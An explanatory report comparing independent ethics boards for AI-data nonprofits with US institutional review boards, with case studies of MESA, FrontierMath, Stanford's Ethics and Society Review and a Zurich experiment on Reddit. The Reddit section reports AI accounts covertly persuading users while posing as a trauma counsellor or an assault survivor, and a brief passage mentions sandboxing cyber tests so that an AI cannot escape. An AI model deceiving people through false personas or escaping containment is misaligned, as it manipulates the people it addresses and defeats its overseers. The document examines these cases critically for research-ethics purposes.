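# Independent ethics oversight boards for AI data and safety projects: membership, powers and differences from institutional review boards

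## What an ethics oversight board is and what data about AI it would oversee

An ethics oversight board is a standing group, mostly from outside an organisation's management, that reviews the ethics of the organisation's work and may advise on it or decide on it. Its charter states its purpose, membership, powers and procedure. Most writing on such boards concerns technology companies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) focuses on companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition also covers employee committees, which senior managers can dissolve at will. An ethics oversight board in the narrower sense has a majority of outsiders.

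Such a board could also serve a nonprofit that collects data about AI. These organisations may hold people's private chats, accusations against companies, and test results that a malicious reader could exploit. They are often legally free to decide what to collect, whom to show it to and what to publish.

Three other bodies are easy to confuse with an ethics oversight board. The governing board consists of the directors or trustees who are legally responsible for the organisation. An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, decides whether covered research on people may start. In the United States, a federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires this approval. A company's advisory board gives managers outside opinions that they may ignore.

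In practice the roles can overlap. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could review publications and releases of AI models much as an IRB reviews research, but would consider safety and ethics in general as well as the protection of research participants. They add that an ethics board can rarely force the governing board to do anything.

### The kinds of data and the people they can harm

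Nonprofits and university projects collect five main kinds of data about AI: incident reports, donated conversations, user surveys, evaluation results and dangerous-capability data.

An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025 according to VCU (2025), a blog of Virginia Commonwealth University. The database's examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. The arrested person may now appear in a searchable public record without having asked to. If an editor attributes an incident to the wrong system, that system's developer suffers. People who submit reports also run a risk. Anonymous contributors have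 submitted 156 new incidents, and some of them may have reason to fear their employers.

Donated conversations are users' chats with an AI system, given to an organisation for study. ChatGPT users can export their whole history, and researchers ask volunteers to share the file. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, about 160 each. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, about 460 each, but accepted only people who had at least 100. WildChat, a public collection of chats from anonymous users, averages fewer than two conversations per user.

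The difference matters because a long chat history can identify the person who wrote it. The software behind *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removes names and contact details in the donor's browser before any data leaves the computer. Even so, the researchers expect that the combination of life events in a history of several years can identify a person. Identification may have legal consequences. *Les conversations avec des chatbots IA peuvent servir de preuves*, a French account of a Washington Post investigation, reports that at least a dozen US civil and criminal cases in the past two years referred to chatbot histories, some of them deeply personal. Courts could also subpoena a copy held by a nonprofit.

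*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such files can contain. The study analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and confirmed 69 in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. One user died by suicide while still messaging the chatbot. Family members supplied some of the logs, so the person who donates a conversation is not always the person who wrote it.

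Other people also appear in these chats, because users describe their partners, patients and colleagues and paste in messages from them. In an extreme case, *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a researcher fed an archive of private messages from LINE, a messaging app, into commercial AI services. The other people in those conversations had not consented, and no institution had reviewed the ethics of the study. The paper lists both as substantial limitations. Harm can also reach people who appear nowhere in the data. For example, a method that guesses caste from chats would work on people who never donated anything. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which studies what AI can infer about donors from logs without names, recorded the caste of its Indian participants but held that information back for a separate study with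 more safeguards.

User surveys record how people use AI and what they think of it. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks the progress and effects of AI, polls and interviews academics, AI researchers and the general public, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Anonymous polls pose little risk to respondents, but an AI researcher who can be identified from an interview quotation could lose their job. Survey answers also become more sensitive when a collector links them to records of behaviour. The National Internet Observatory offers academics browsing data from about 10,000 volunteers, collected through a browser extension, and says in *For Researchers* that it will add data on their use of generative AI. The quality of survey data matters to the public too, because policy based on the answers of unrepresentative volunteers will suit everyone else badly.

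Evaluation results record how an AI system performed on a test. Developers have the most to lose from these results, because a wrong score can make their system look worse than it is, and something they showed the testers in confidence can leak. A faulty test can also harm the public, who may trust a system because it wrongly appears safe. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of that risk, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

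Dangerous-capability data consists of test questions, model outputs or results that could help someone cause serious harm if they leaked. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. METR used to list finding new security exploits among the things AI would probably do one day, but removed it because AI can now do it. Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* advertises for an engineer to build cybersecurity tests and keep them safe to run, which includes securing the test environment so that the AI can't escape. A leak could harm members of the public who have no connection to the data, and a consent form can't protect them. Schuett and colleagues classify such material as "infohazards", information that is harmful to spread, and propose that an ethics board could write the policy for handling it.

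### What collectors publish about their own oversight

No nonprofit that collects data about AI appears to have an independent ethics oversight board. A short search in December 2026 found none, though a nonprofit may have one without publicizing it. The information that the best-known collectors publish about themselves is mostly about governance and money.

The AI Incident Database lists a governing board with three voting directors, an executive director, and editors who process submissions. It invites people interested in its governance to get in touch. The three directors work on AI risk, testing and safety, and could well object to a doubtful entry. But they are also legally responsible for the organisation, and the database names no outside ethics reviewer.

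METR has concentrated on conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, and publishes a conflicts policy, although it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists these engagements and six questions the organisation considers before it takes on a partner. The questions cover matters including whether Epoch will keep full editorial independence, whether it can publish the work and whether the price is right, but none is about who might be harmed.

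An outside reviewer might have helped Epoch AI when it developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI funded the work, and Epoch told only those contributors who asked about the funding. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems, which lowered confidence in its models' scores. Epoch has since called the partial disclosure a mistake and promised to keep ownership of future tests, offer AI companies equal access and disclose funding without being asked. An ethics oversight board that saw the contract at the start might have asked what the mathematicians knew about the funding, but it might also have missed the problem, because a board learns only what the organisation shows it.

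People who collect chatbot conversations tend to rely on a university's ethics review. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group for people harmed by chatbots, sends questionnaires to them and their relatives and puts them in touch with academics, lawyers and journalists, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied came through this group, which obtained people's consent and had identifiers removed from the logs before the researchers saw them. An IRB approved the study, and the researchers will not release the logs in full. The IRB's approval covers the research but not the group's other dealings with the same people, such as introducing them to lawyers and journalists, which are left to the group.

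The University of Sydney's research ethics committee has approved a project that invites people to donate their AI chats. Sentio University is building a dataset on AI and mental health with help from clinicians, according to its *Call for Participants*. It has turned to an outside IRB, the Biomedical Research Alliance of New York, for at least some of its research, and its *Participant Informed Consent (Phase 2)* gives participants that board's telephone number. The same form allows the university to remove identifiers from the data and then share it with other researchers without asking participants again.

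*Bowling with ChatGPT* will delete its donated data within three years of the project's end because an ethics review board suggested it. A permanent collection has no end date from which to set such a deadline. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, is asking researchers what they would need from an independent repository of donated chats that could serve many studies for years. Its outline covers anonymity and the bias from relying on volunteers, but does not say who would decide on requests for access.

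### The MESA board

The closest real example of an ethics board at this scale belongs to MESA, a university project that handles scientific data in general rather than data about AI. The University of Arizona describes MESA as an open-source platform whose AI agents help scientists find, combine and use each other's data. According to Pere (2026), in *NSF awards $4.6M for AI platform speeding scientific discovery*, the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, is paying $4.6 million for a two-year prototype.

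The project set up an ethics board after a reviewer of its grant proposal recommended one. MESA's *AI Ethics Advisory Board* provides for three or four outside experts, who meet twice a year and receive an honorarium and travel costs. A line about expenses implies about four meetings a year, but the calendar shows four over two years. The experts review the data policy, the safety of the AI agents, and who can use the platform. They also consider whether the plan for further funding serves the public as well as it serves the funders.

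The page describes the project as "governed by" this board, which is too strong, because the board only advises. The lead researcher and an internal committee decide whether to adopt a recommendation and record their reasons in the minutes. This is close to a duty to respond, which requires an organisation to either follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. However, MESA plans to publish only a summary of the recommendations and does not promise to publish the reasons. The board's independence is also open to doubt, because the project picks members from among its early users and community partners, who presumably want the platform to succeed. Their declarations of interest go into the internal committee's minutes. Nobody can yet judge how the arrangement works, since the award was announced only in August 2026 and the page names no members. The project does show that a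 small team can plan for a board without great expense.

### An invented nonprofit and three decisions

A hypothetical nonprofit illustrates what a board would have to deal with. It has 12 staff and a budget of $3 million a year, and a single AI company provides 40% of it ($1.2 million). The nonprofit holds 20,000 donated conversations, runs a public database of AI incidents, and keeps unpublished results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Each of these collections resembles real ones.

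Before it ruled on anything, a board would want to know whether donors gave whole histories or single sessions. If they gave whole histories, as donors did for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* and *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the 20,000 conversations might come from as few as 43 to 124 people, each fairly easy to recognise. If they gave single sessions, as in WildChat, there could be 11,000 donors, each with much less at risk.

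Suppose that teenagers begin to offer the invented nonprofit their chats. There is a good case for accepting them, because a collection without minors would miss some of the users people worry about most. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of US teenagers reported regular use of AI for companionship. The Center for Humane Technology recalls the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and observes that outsiders know what was said only because his family looked for the records and went to court. But a fifteen-year-old is badly placed to judge what a complete chat history might reveal ten years later. Parental consent is the usual remedy, but parents who want to know what they are agreeing to have a reason to read the chats, which may be about them. One compromise would be to accept chats only from people who have turned eighteen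 and want to donate what they wrote earlier.

Next, an AI company asks the invented nonprofit for access to the conversations. It might use them to find out where its chatbot fails people in distress, as many donors would hope, or to train a more engaging product. If the company still holds the original chats, it could also match the donated text against its own records and find the account, however carefully the nonprofit had removed the names. *How People Use ChatGPT* plans to give access only to academics, under an agreement that forbids re-identification, redistribution and commercial use. The nonprofit could copy those terms, but if the company asking for access also pays 40% of the nonprofit's budget, the nonprofit's managers are poor judges of whether to insist on them.

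The remaining decision is how much of a test result to publish. The invented nonprofit's staff find that a widely used model gives real help with a serious cyberattack. Publishing everything would warn users and governments and press the developer to fix the fault, but it would also tell attackers which model to use and what to ask it. Schuett and colleagues discuss two compromises for releasing AI models. Staged release starts with a less powerful version to see whether anyone misuses it, and structured access screens people before they can use the model. Either could be adapted to a test result. The nonprofit might announce the finding, withhold the prompts that produced it, and show the details to vetted security researchers while the developer works on a fix. Deciding how long to wait for the fix is harder, especially if the model belongs to the nonprofit's funder, because outsiders would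 then suspect that the nonprofit was keeping quiet because of the money, even if its real reason was caution.

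## How institutional review boards work and where their authority ends

The US system of IRBs grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress created a national commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), and justice in who bears the burdens of research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based its regulations largely on that report. According to HHS, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule.

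The current version of the Common Rule took effect in July 2018. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets it out section by section. The section headings had not changed as of June 2026, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

### How an IRB reaches a decision

Section 46.107 requires an IRB to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be concerned mainly with scientific areas, at least one mainly with nonscientific areas, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. On a five-member IRB, the other four may all be employees of the institution, so an IRB can have far fewer outsiders than an ethics oversight board. Members with a conflict of interest must recuse themselves from the case, though the IRB may still ask them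 for information. An IRB that lacks expertise, for example in how people can be re-identified from chat logs, can invite a specialist, who may advise but not vote.

Under section 46.108, more than half of the members must attend a meeting, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve a study. In an IRB of five, two members can therefore approve a study when three attend, and the member from outside the institution need not be present.

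Some studies qualify for a quicker process called expedited review. They must fall into categories that HHS has listed and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. The chair or one experienced member reviews the study alone and may approve it or require changes, but the board can reject it only at a full meeting.

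Section 46.109 lets an IRB approve research, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If the IRB rejects a study, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. It may also send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent. Researchers who want to change an approved study must get the IRB's approval first, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. Studies that need a meeting of the full board generally come back for review at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains.

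An IRB may approve a study only if it meets every criterion in section 46.111. The design must be sound and must not expose subjects to needless risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Researchers must select subjects fairly, and must obtain and document their consent unless the IRB waives this. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need additional safeguards. A researcher studying suicidal messages in donated conversations might have to explain why the study needs whole chat histories instead of excerpts, and who would see them.

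An IRB's binding power rests mainly on section 46.112, which bars the institution's officials from approving a study that no IRB has approved. They may still block a study that an IRB has approved, perhaps because it costs too much.

Under Section 46.113, an IRB can suspend or end its approval of research already under way if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report the decision and its reasons to the researcher, the institution's officials and the responsible federal agency.

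These decisions are enforced through federal funding. Agencies may fund covered research only at institutions that have promised in writing to follow the rule. An agency can restrict this promise, known as an assurance, or attach conditions to it. A university that ignored its IRB could lose federal grants, so it has much more at stake than an organisation without such grants.

### What falls outside the Common Rule

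The rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Privately funded research is usually outside it, with some exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules. Many universities also send privately funded studies to their IRBs as a matter of policy. But an AI company that experiments on its users with its own money, or a nonprofit funded by donations, can often proceed without IRB review.

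The activity must also count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Journalism, biography and oral history do not count when they focus on the particular people they describe. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot only to learn which one customers prefer could argue that it seeks no generalizable knowledge.

The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that nobody would make it public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or could "readily" find out.

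The word "readily" in the Common Rule's definition of identifiable information was always vague, and AI makes it harder to apply, because a model might easily trace a chat log that no human reader could. The 2018 version required the agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiable information within a year and at least every four years afterwards, in consultation with re-identification experts. The agencies must also assess whether particular analytic technologies produce identifiable information, and publish a list of those that do. A model that can identify who wrote an anonymous chat would be an obvious candidate for that list.

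Even research on human subjects may be exempt. A survey or interview study of adults is exempt if the researcher records the answers without identifying the respondents, or if disclosure could not reasonably harm their legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither condition holds, a limited IRB review of privacy and confidentiality is enough. Research that reuses existing information is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifiers, does not contact the people concerned and does not try to re-identify them.

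These exemptions made more sense when reading public material was slow. A researcher can now have a model read years of someone's public posts and guess their health, religion or politics. The definition of a human subject covers people about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, which might include such guesses. But the researcher could still claim an exemption because the posts themselves are public.

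Even when an IRB reviews a study, section 46.111(a)(2) says that its assessment of risks should leave out the distant consequences of using the findings, such as effects on public policy. Suppose that volunteers consent to a federally funded study that trains a model to detect depression from chats. The IRB will examine the consent form and the security of the data, but it cannot consider the risk that employers could later run the model on millions of job applicants. It may, however, count the importance of the knowledge, including its distant benefits, in the study's favour.

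This restriction has a reasonable justification. Without it, members who disliked the likely conclusions of a study on policing or immigration could refuse it by arguing that the results would lead to bad policy. IRB members also have no special skill in predicting how society will use a finding. The restriction is harder to justify for AI research, because a study may produce a working model or dataset that others can misuse within days of its release. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, a separate panel, was designed to consider this kind of societal harm.

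### The test applied to the invented nonprofit

The invented nonprofit's known funding is private, so the Common Rule probably does not apply to it. A federal grant would change that, but only for the study it funded. Suppose the National Science Foundation funded a study of each of the nonprofit's three datasets.

The 20,000 donated conversations would need IRB review. The nonprofit deals with donors directly and obtains information about their lives, which makes them human subjects under the part of the definition that covers interaction. Removing names in the donor's browser would not change this, because that part applies whether or not anyone can identify the donors. The exemptions do not clearly fit either, because uploading a chat history is neither a survey nor an interview. An IRB might use expedited review if it judged the risk minimal, but that judgment would be hard to defend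 for complete histories that include suicidal thoughts or evidence of crimes.

The other people in the chats have weaker protection. A donor's husband is a human subject only if the researchers can readily work out who he is, which is easy if they know the donor's name. A donor who has died is not a human subject, since the definition covers only living people. An additional part of the HHS regulations covers teenagers and generally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement.

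Donors also have less protection as their data is passed on. If the nonprofit gives another researcher a copy without identifiers, and that researcher neither contacts donors nor tries to re-identify them, the new study needs no IRB approval. The donors may have no say either. The original consent form must state whether their data could be shared without identifiers and without asking them again, but it can simply state that this could happen. An AI company that used its own money and wanted the conversations to improve its product would normally need no IRB approval, however sensitive they were.

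If the nonprofit wanted to keep identifiable conversations for many future studies, it could ask donors for "broad consent". It would have to describe the types of research, the kinds of institution that might receive the data and how long it would keep the data, even if indefinitely. It would also have to warn donors that they might not be told about particular studies, including some they would have refused. An IRB would check the consent and some of the privacy arrangements, but would not weigh the overall risks and benefits of the collection. If a donor refused broad consent, no IRB could later waive the need for that donor's consent.

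Most of the incident database would not need IRB review. Its entries describe public events, usually from published reports, and the exemption for public information covers them even where they name people. A man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error would have no IRB to turn to if he wanted his name removed. An employee who anonymously reports a fault in their company's AI system could lose their job, but they are probably not a human subject either, because the information is about the system and not about them. Victims would be human subjects if the nonprofit interviewed them about their own injuries for a study, though the interview exemption might apply.

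The dangerous-capability data would not need IRB review, even if publishing it would help someone attack a hospital's computers, because test questions and model outputs are not information about a living person. If the nonprofit recruited volunteers to see how much a model helped them with a simulated attack, the volunteers would be human subjects. The IRB would then be responsible for protecting them, but its remit would still not cover people harmed by someone who used the published results.

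### Hiring an independent IRB

An organisation does not need an IRB of its own. Ropes & Gray's *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023) explains that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sorts IRBs into five categories. One is the independent IRB, which is not affiliated with the organisations whose research it reviews. Many of these are companies that charge for each review. Sentio University used an independent IRB, the Biomedical Research Alliance of New York, for AI research.

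For a covered study, the invented nonprofit would first file an assurance with HHS. It would then sign an agreement with the independent IRB, stating that it relies on that IRB and listing each side's duties. Section 46.103(e) requires this record but leaves its form fairly open. The nonprofit would submit the study plan and consent form, make any changes the IRB required, and wait for approval before approaching donors. Afterwards it would report problems and proposed changes. If something went seriously wrong, the report to HHS would have to make clear which institution ran the study and which reviewed it. HHS noted in its newsletter for April and May 2026 that confusion between the two is one of the most common reasons it has to ask for more information.

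The nonprofit could also hire an independent IRB to review a study that the Common Rule does not cover. Experienced outsiders would then read its consent forms, and their review might satisfy a journal or a university partner. The IRB's decision would bind the nonprofit only to the extent that their contract or the nonprofit's own policies required. The IRB would still apply criteria designed to protect research subjects, so it would probably offer little guidance on whether to publish a dangerous test result.

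An IRB that charges for reviews may lose customers if it often refuses studies. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* suggests that this pressure may be greater on commercial IRBs backed by private equity, which some experts regard as beholden to their clients or owners. University IRBs also have a conflict of interest, because the university wants the grant. A nonprofit that gets 40% of its budget from one AI company has a similar conflict.

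### Evidence on the quality of IRB decisions

In the best-known test of IRBs, reported in GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators created fictitious companies, forged documents and invented a medical device. They set up an IRB that existed only on paper, and HHS accepted an assurance application that relied on it. They also sent three real IRBs a plan for a fake trial of the device. According to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, reviewers at two of them called it "awful" and "a piece of junk", and one reviewer said it was the riskiest proposal they had seen on that board. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, found it "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously.

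Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that all three were independent IRBs and that Coast closed after the test. Three IRBs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and two of the three refused the protocol. Still, the test shows that approval can depend on which IRB a researcher chooses. Section 46.112 requires approval from "an IRB", and the Common Rule does not require a researcher to tell one IRB that another has already refused. A real company with the same plan could have been refused by two IRBs and then started its trial with Coast's approval.

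IRBs can also reach inconsistent decisions about the same study. Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, as they report in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, so by their standard about three quarters of the sites chose the wrong procedure. Local conditions could explain some differences between IRBs, but they are unlikely to explain a range from exemption to rejection.

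Nobody knows how well IRBs protect people overall. The United States has about 2,300 of them, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), and federal agencies inspect few. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit them all. GAO found that the agencies had not examined how many inspections they needed or assessed whether IRBs are effective. The University of Pennsylvania cites the second finding as a reason to study IRB effectiveness. Inspectors can check that a quorum attended and that the minutes are in order, but these checks don't show whether the review made subjects safer.

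### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Outside the United States, a research ethics committee may have less power than an American IRB. A University of Zurich experiment shows the possible consequences. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers wanted to know how often AI could earn a "delta", which users award for a reply that persuades them.

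The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, a language model saw only the title and text of the post. In the second, it also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on past comments that won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style. A researcher read every comment to catch harmful ones.

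The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In some comments, the AI claimed a false identity, such as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI won deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. That comparison is less reliable than the one between the three AI conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans.

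The university's ethics committee had seen the project in advance. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that such assessments are recommendations without legal force and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

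The researchers did not follow the committee's advice, and it is hard to see how they could have without designing a different study. People who knew they were arguing with a machine might have responded differently, and the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The committee had no power to make its advice binding. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary that the committee had approved the study, which readers would have taken to mean that it was satisfied.

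The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment on April 26, 2025. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, though it had given the lead researcher a warning. A day later, Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers had disregarded the committee's recommendations and that the university planned a stricter review process. Reddit prepared legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish their results.

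If a federal agency had funded the experiment, the researchers would have needed approval from an American IRB before starting. They could not have used the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, because it excludes deception unless people agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. The IRB could have required the researchers to follow the forum's rules as a condition of approval, and suspended the study when it learned that they were breaking them.

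But the IRB might have approved the study. An IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. A study that uses identifiable private information must also need it in identifiable form. Where appropriate, researchers must inform the subjects afterwards. The Zurich researchers could have argued that the risk was minimal because strangers on Reddit mislead each other every day. An IRB member could have replied that a survivor of abuse who confides in a false trauma counsellor faces more than an everyday risk. The bioethicist Samia Hurst takes a stricter view of consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She says that people who take part in a study are providing a service, and that researchers must inform them of the risks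 even when these are low.

The harm to r/ChangeMyView as a forum would have fitted poorly into an IRB's review, because the criteria in section 46.111 concern risks to subjects. The forum's users now have more reason to wonder whether someone confiding in them is a real person, even if they never received an AI comment. The moderators spoke for the forum as a whole, but nobody had consulted them before the experiment began.

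### US oversight and guidance on AI since 2025

While Zurich promised stricter review, the United States was cutting the bodies that advise and supervise IRBs. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, founded in 2003 and made up of expert volunteers, had been the main federal source of advice on new kinds of research. HHS terminated it effective March 31, 2025. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) lists the use of AI in research on people among the subjects of the committee's recent advice. HHS still keeps the committee's recommendations online, but the committee can no longer update them for newer AI systems.

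The Office for Human Research Protections, which supervises IRBs for HHS, also shrank. The government had created it after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-transfer trial in 1999. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025), a critical account from the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that the office had about 10 staff by spring 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength. Its director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study provisions of the Common Rule. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that her removal disrupted this work.

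Even before the cuts, one serious case could take up most of the time of the office's compliance division. After a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, investigators found wider failures, including in how the institute's IRB reviewed research. The division's head at the time estimated that the case took 60–70% of the division's time, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. With a quarter of its full staff, the office could hardly run two such investigations at once.

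The changes in 2026 have mostly concerned paperwork and speed. In the spring, HHS introduced a shorter assurance form, which would slightly reduce the paperwork for a small nonprofit with its first federal grant. In June, HHS announced a programme to speed up clinical trials. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) reports that the plans include a possible FDA rule that would make one IRB responsible for each multi-site study. The Common Rule already requires this for most federally funded studies within the United States. A single IRB would prevent contradictory rulings like those the veterans' study received, but no other IRB would be there to catch its mistakes.

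None of these changes gives IRBs new instructions on AI, and the Common Rule's main text on review and consent does not mention it. An IRB that receives a study of chatbot logs must work from the general definitions of identifiable information and minimal risk. HHS could help by using its existing duty to re-examine what counts as identifiable, or by issuing the privacy guidance that section 46.111 requires it to issue. Until then, two IRBs could disagree about whether the same chat logs, which contain no names, involve any human subjects.

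## Ethics review of harms to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with a rejected grant application. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email in which the philosopher Debra Satz observed that IRBs assess risks to human subjects but not to human society. Bernstein, Satz and several colleagues designed a separate review of risks to society and launched it in 2020 with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives research grants.

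Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they tied the review to grants because researchers often need funding and must apply for it early in a project. Most AI research at Stanford never goes before the IRB, and voluntary checklists reach only people who already care about ethics. Some AI conferences ask for an ethics statement, but only at publication, after researchers have chosen their data and built their model.

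### How the Stanford review works

Researchers attach a statement of at least a page to their application. In the first part, they describe their project's risks to the society it is meant for, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second part, they state what researchers in their field should do about such risks and how their own design follows that advice. For example, a team whose medical algorithm might work less well for Black patients could say that all such algorithms need an audit, and then describe the data it will collect to audit its own. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

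HAI first judges the applications' scientific merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two members of the ESR's panel read each application, including one from the project's broad field and one from a contrasting field. The first panel's members came from nine departments, from computer science to anthropology, but all worked for Stanford. Each reader writes comments and scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The researchers never see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores, and decides which projects to recommend at once and which researchers must first answer its comments.

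The first comments are anonymous, because reviewers and applicants may be colleagues. The panel's chairs handle the rest of the exchange by email or in a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this takes one to two weeks, and the researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the original statement. HAI releases the money only after the researchers complete the process and the ESR sends its recommendation. The ESR can recommend against a project as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

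One of the larger projects was a plan to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and who would be represented in the data. It also raised the concern that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those easiest to engage and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts on educational equity.

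The panel got less from a team that wanted to measure stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what would happen once companies sold the product. They eventually agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. These descriptions may influence other engineers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore them.

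### Results of the Stanford evaluation

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the seed projects (29%). Three of those 10 went through more than one round. The ESR eventually recommended all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues compared what the researchers and the panel wrote about the 35 seed projects. On 26 of them, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers wrote most often about whether their data or participants were representative (18 projects), while panelists wrote most often about harm to particular groups (11 projects). The panel was less helpful with remedies, proposing specific ones for six projects and suggesting a collaborator for two. Some researchers complained that it listed concerns without saying how serious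 they were. Both sides also spent time on matters such as consent and data security, which the IRB should handle.

The lead researchers of 23 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the ESR again, though 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required. Of all respondents, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Because so few researchers answered, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%.

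Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made. One of them was reconsidering a whole project on well-being in buildings and might make privacy its main research question. Another six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected to make one. Five said the ESR had changed nothing, and one said the comments came too late because the researcher already had the data.

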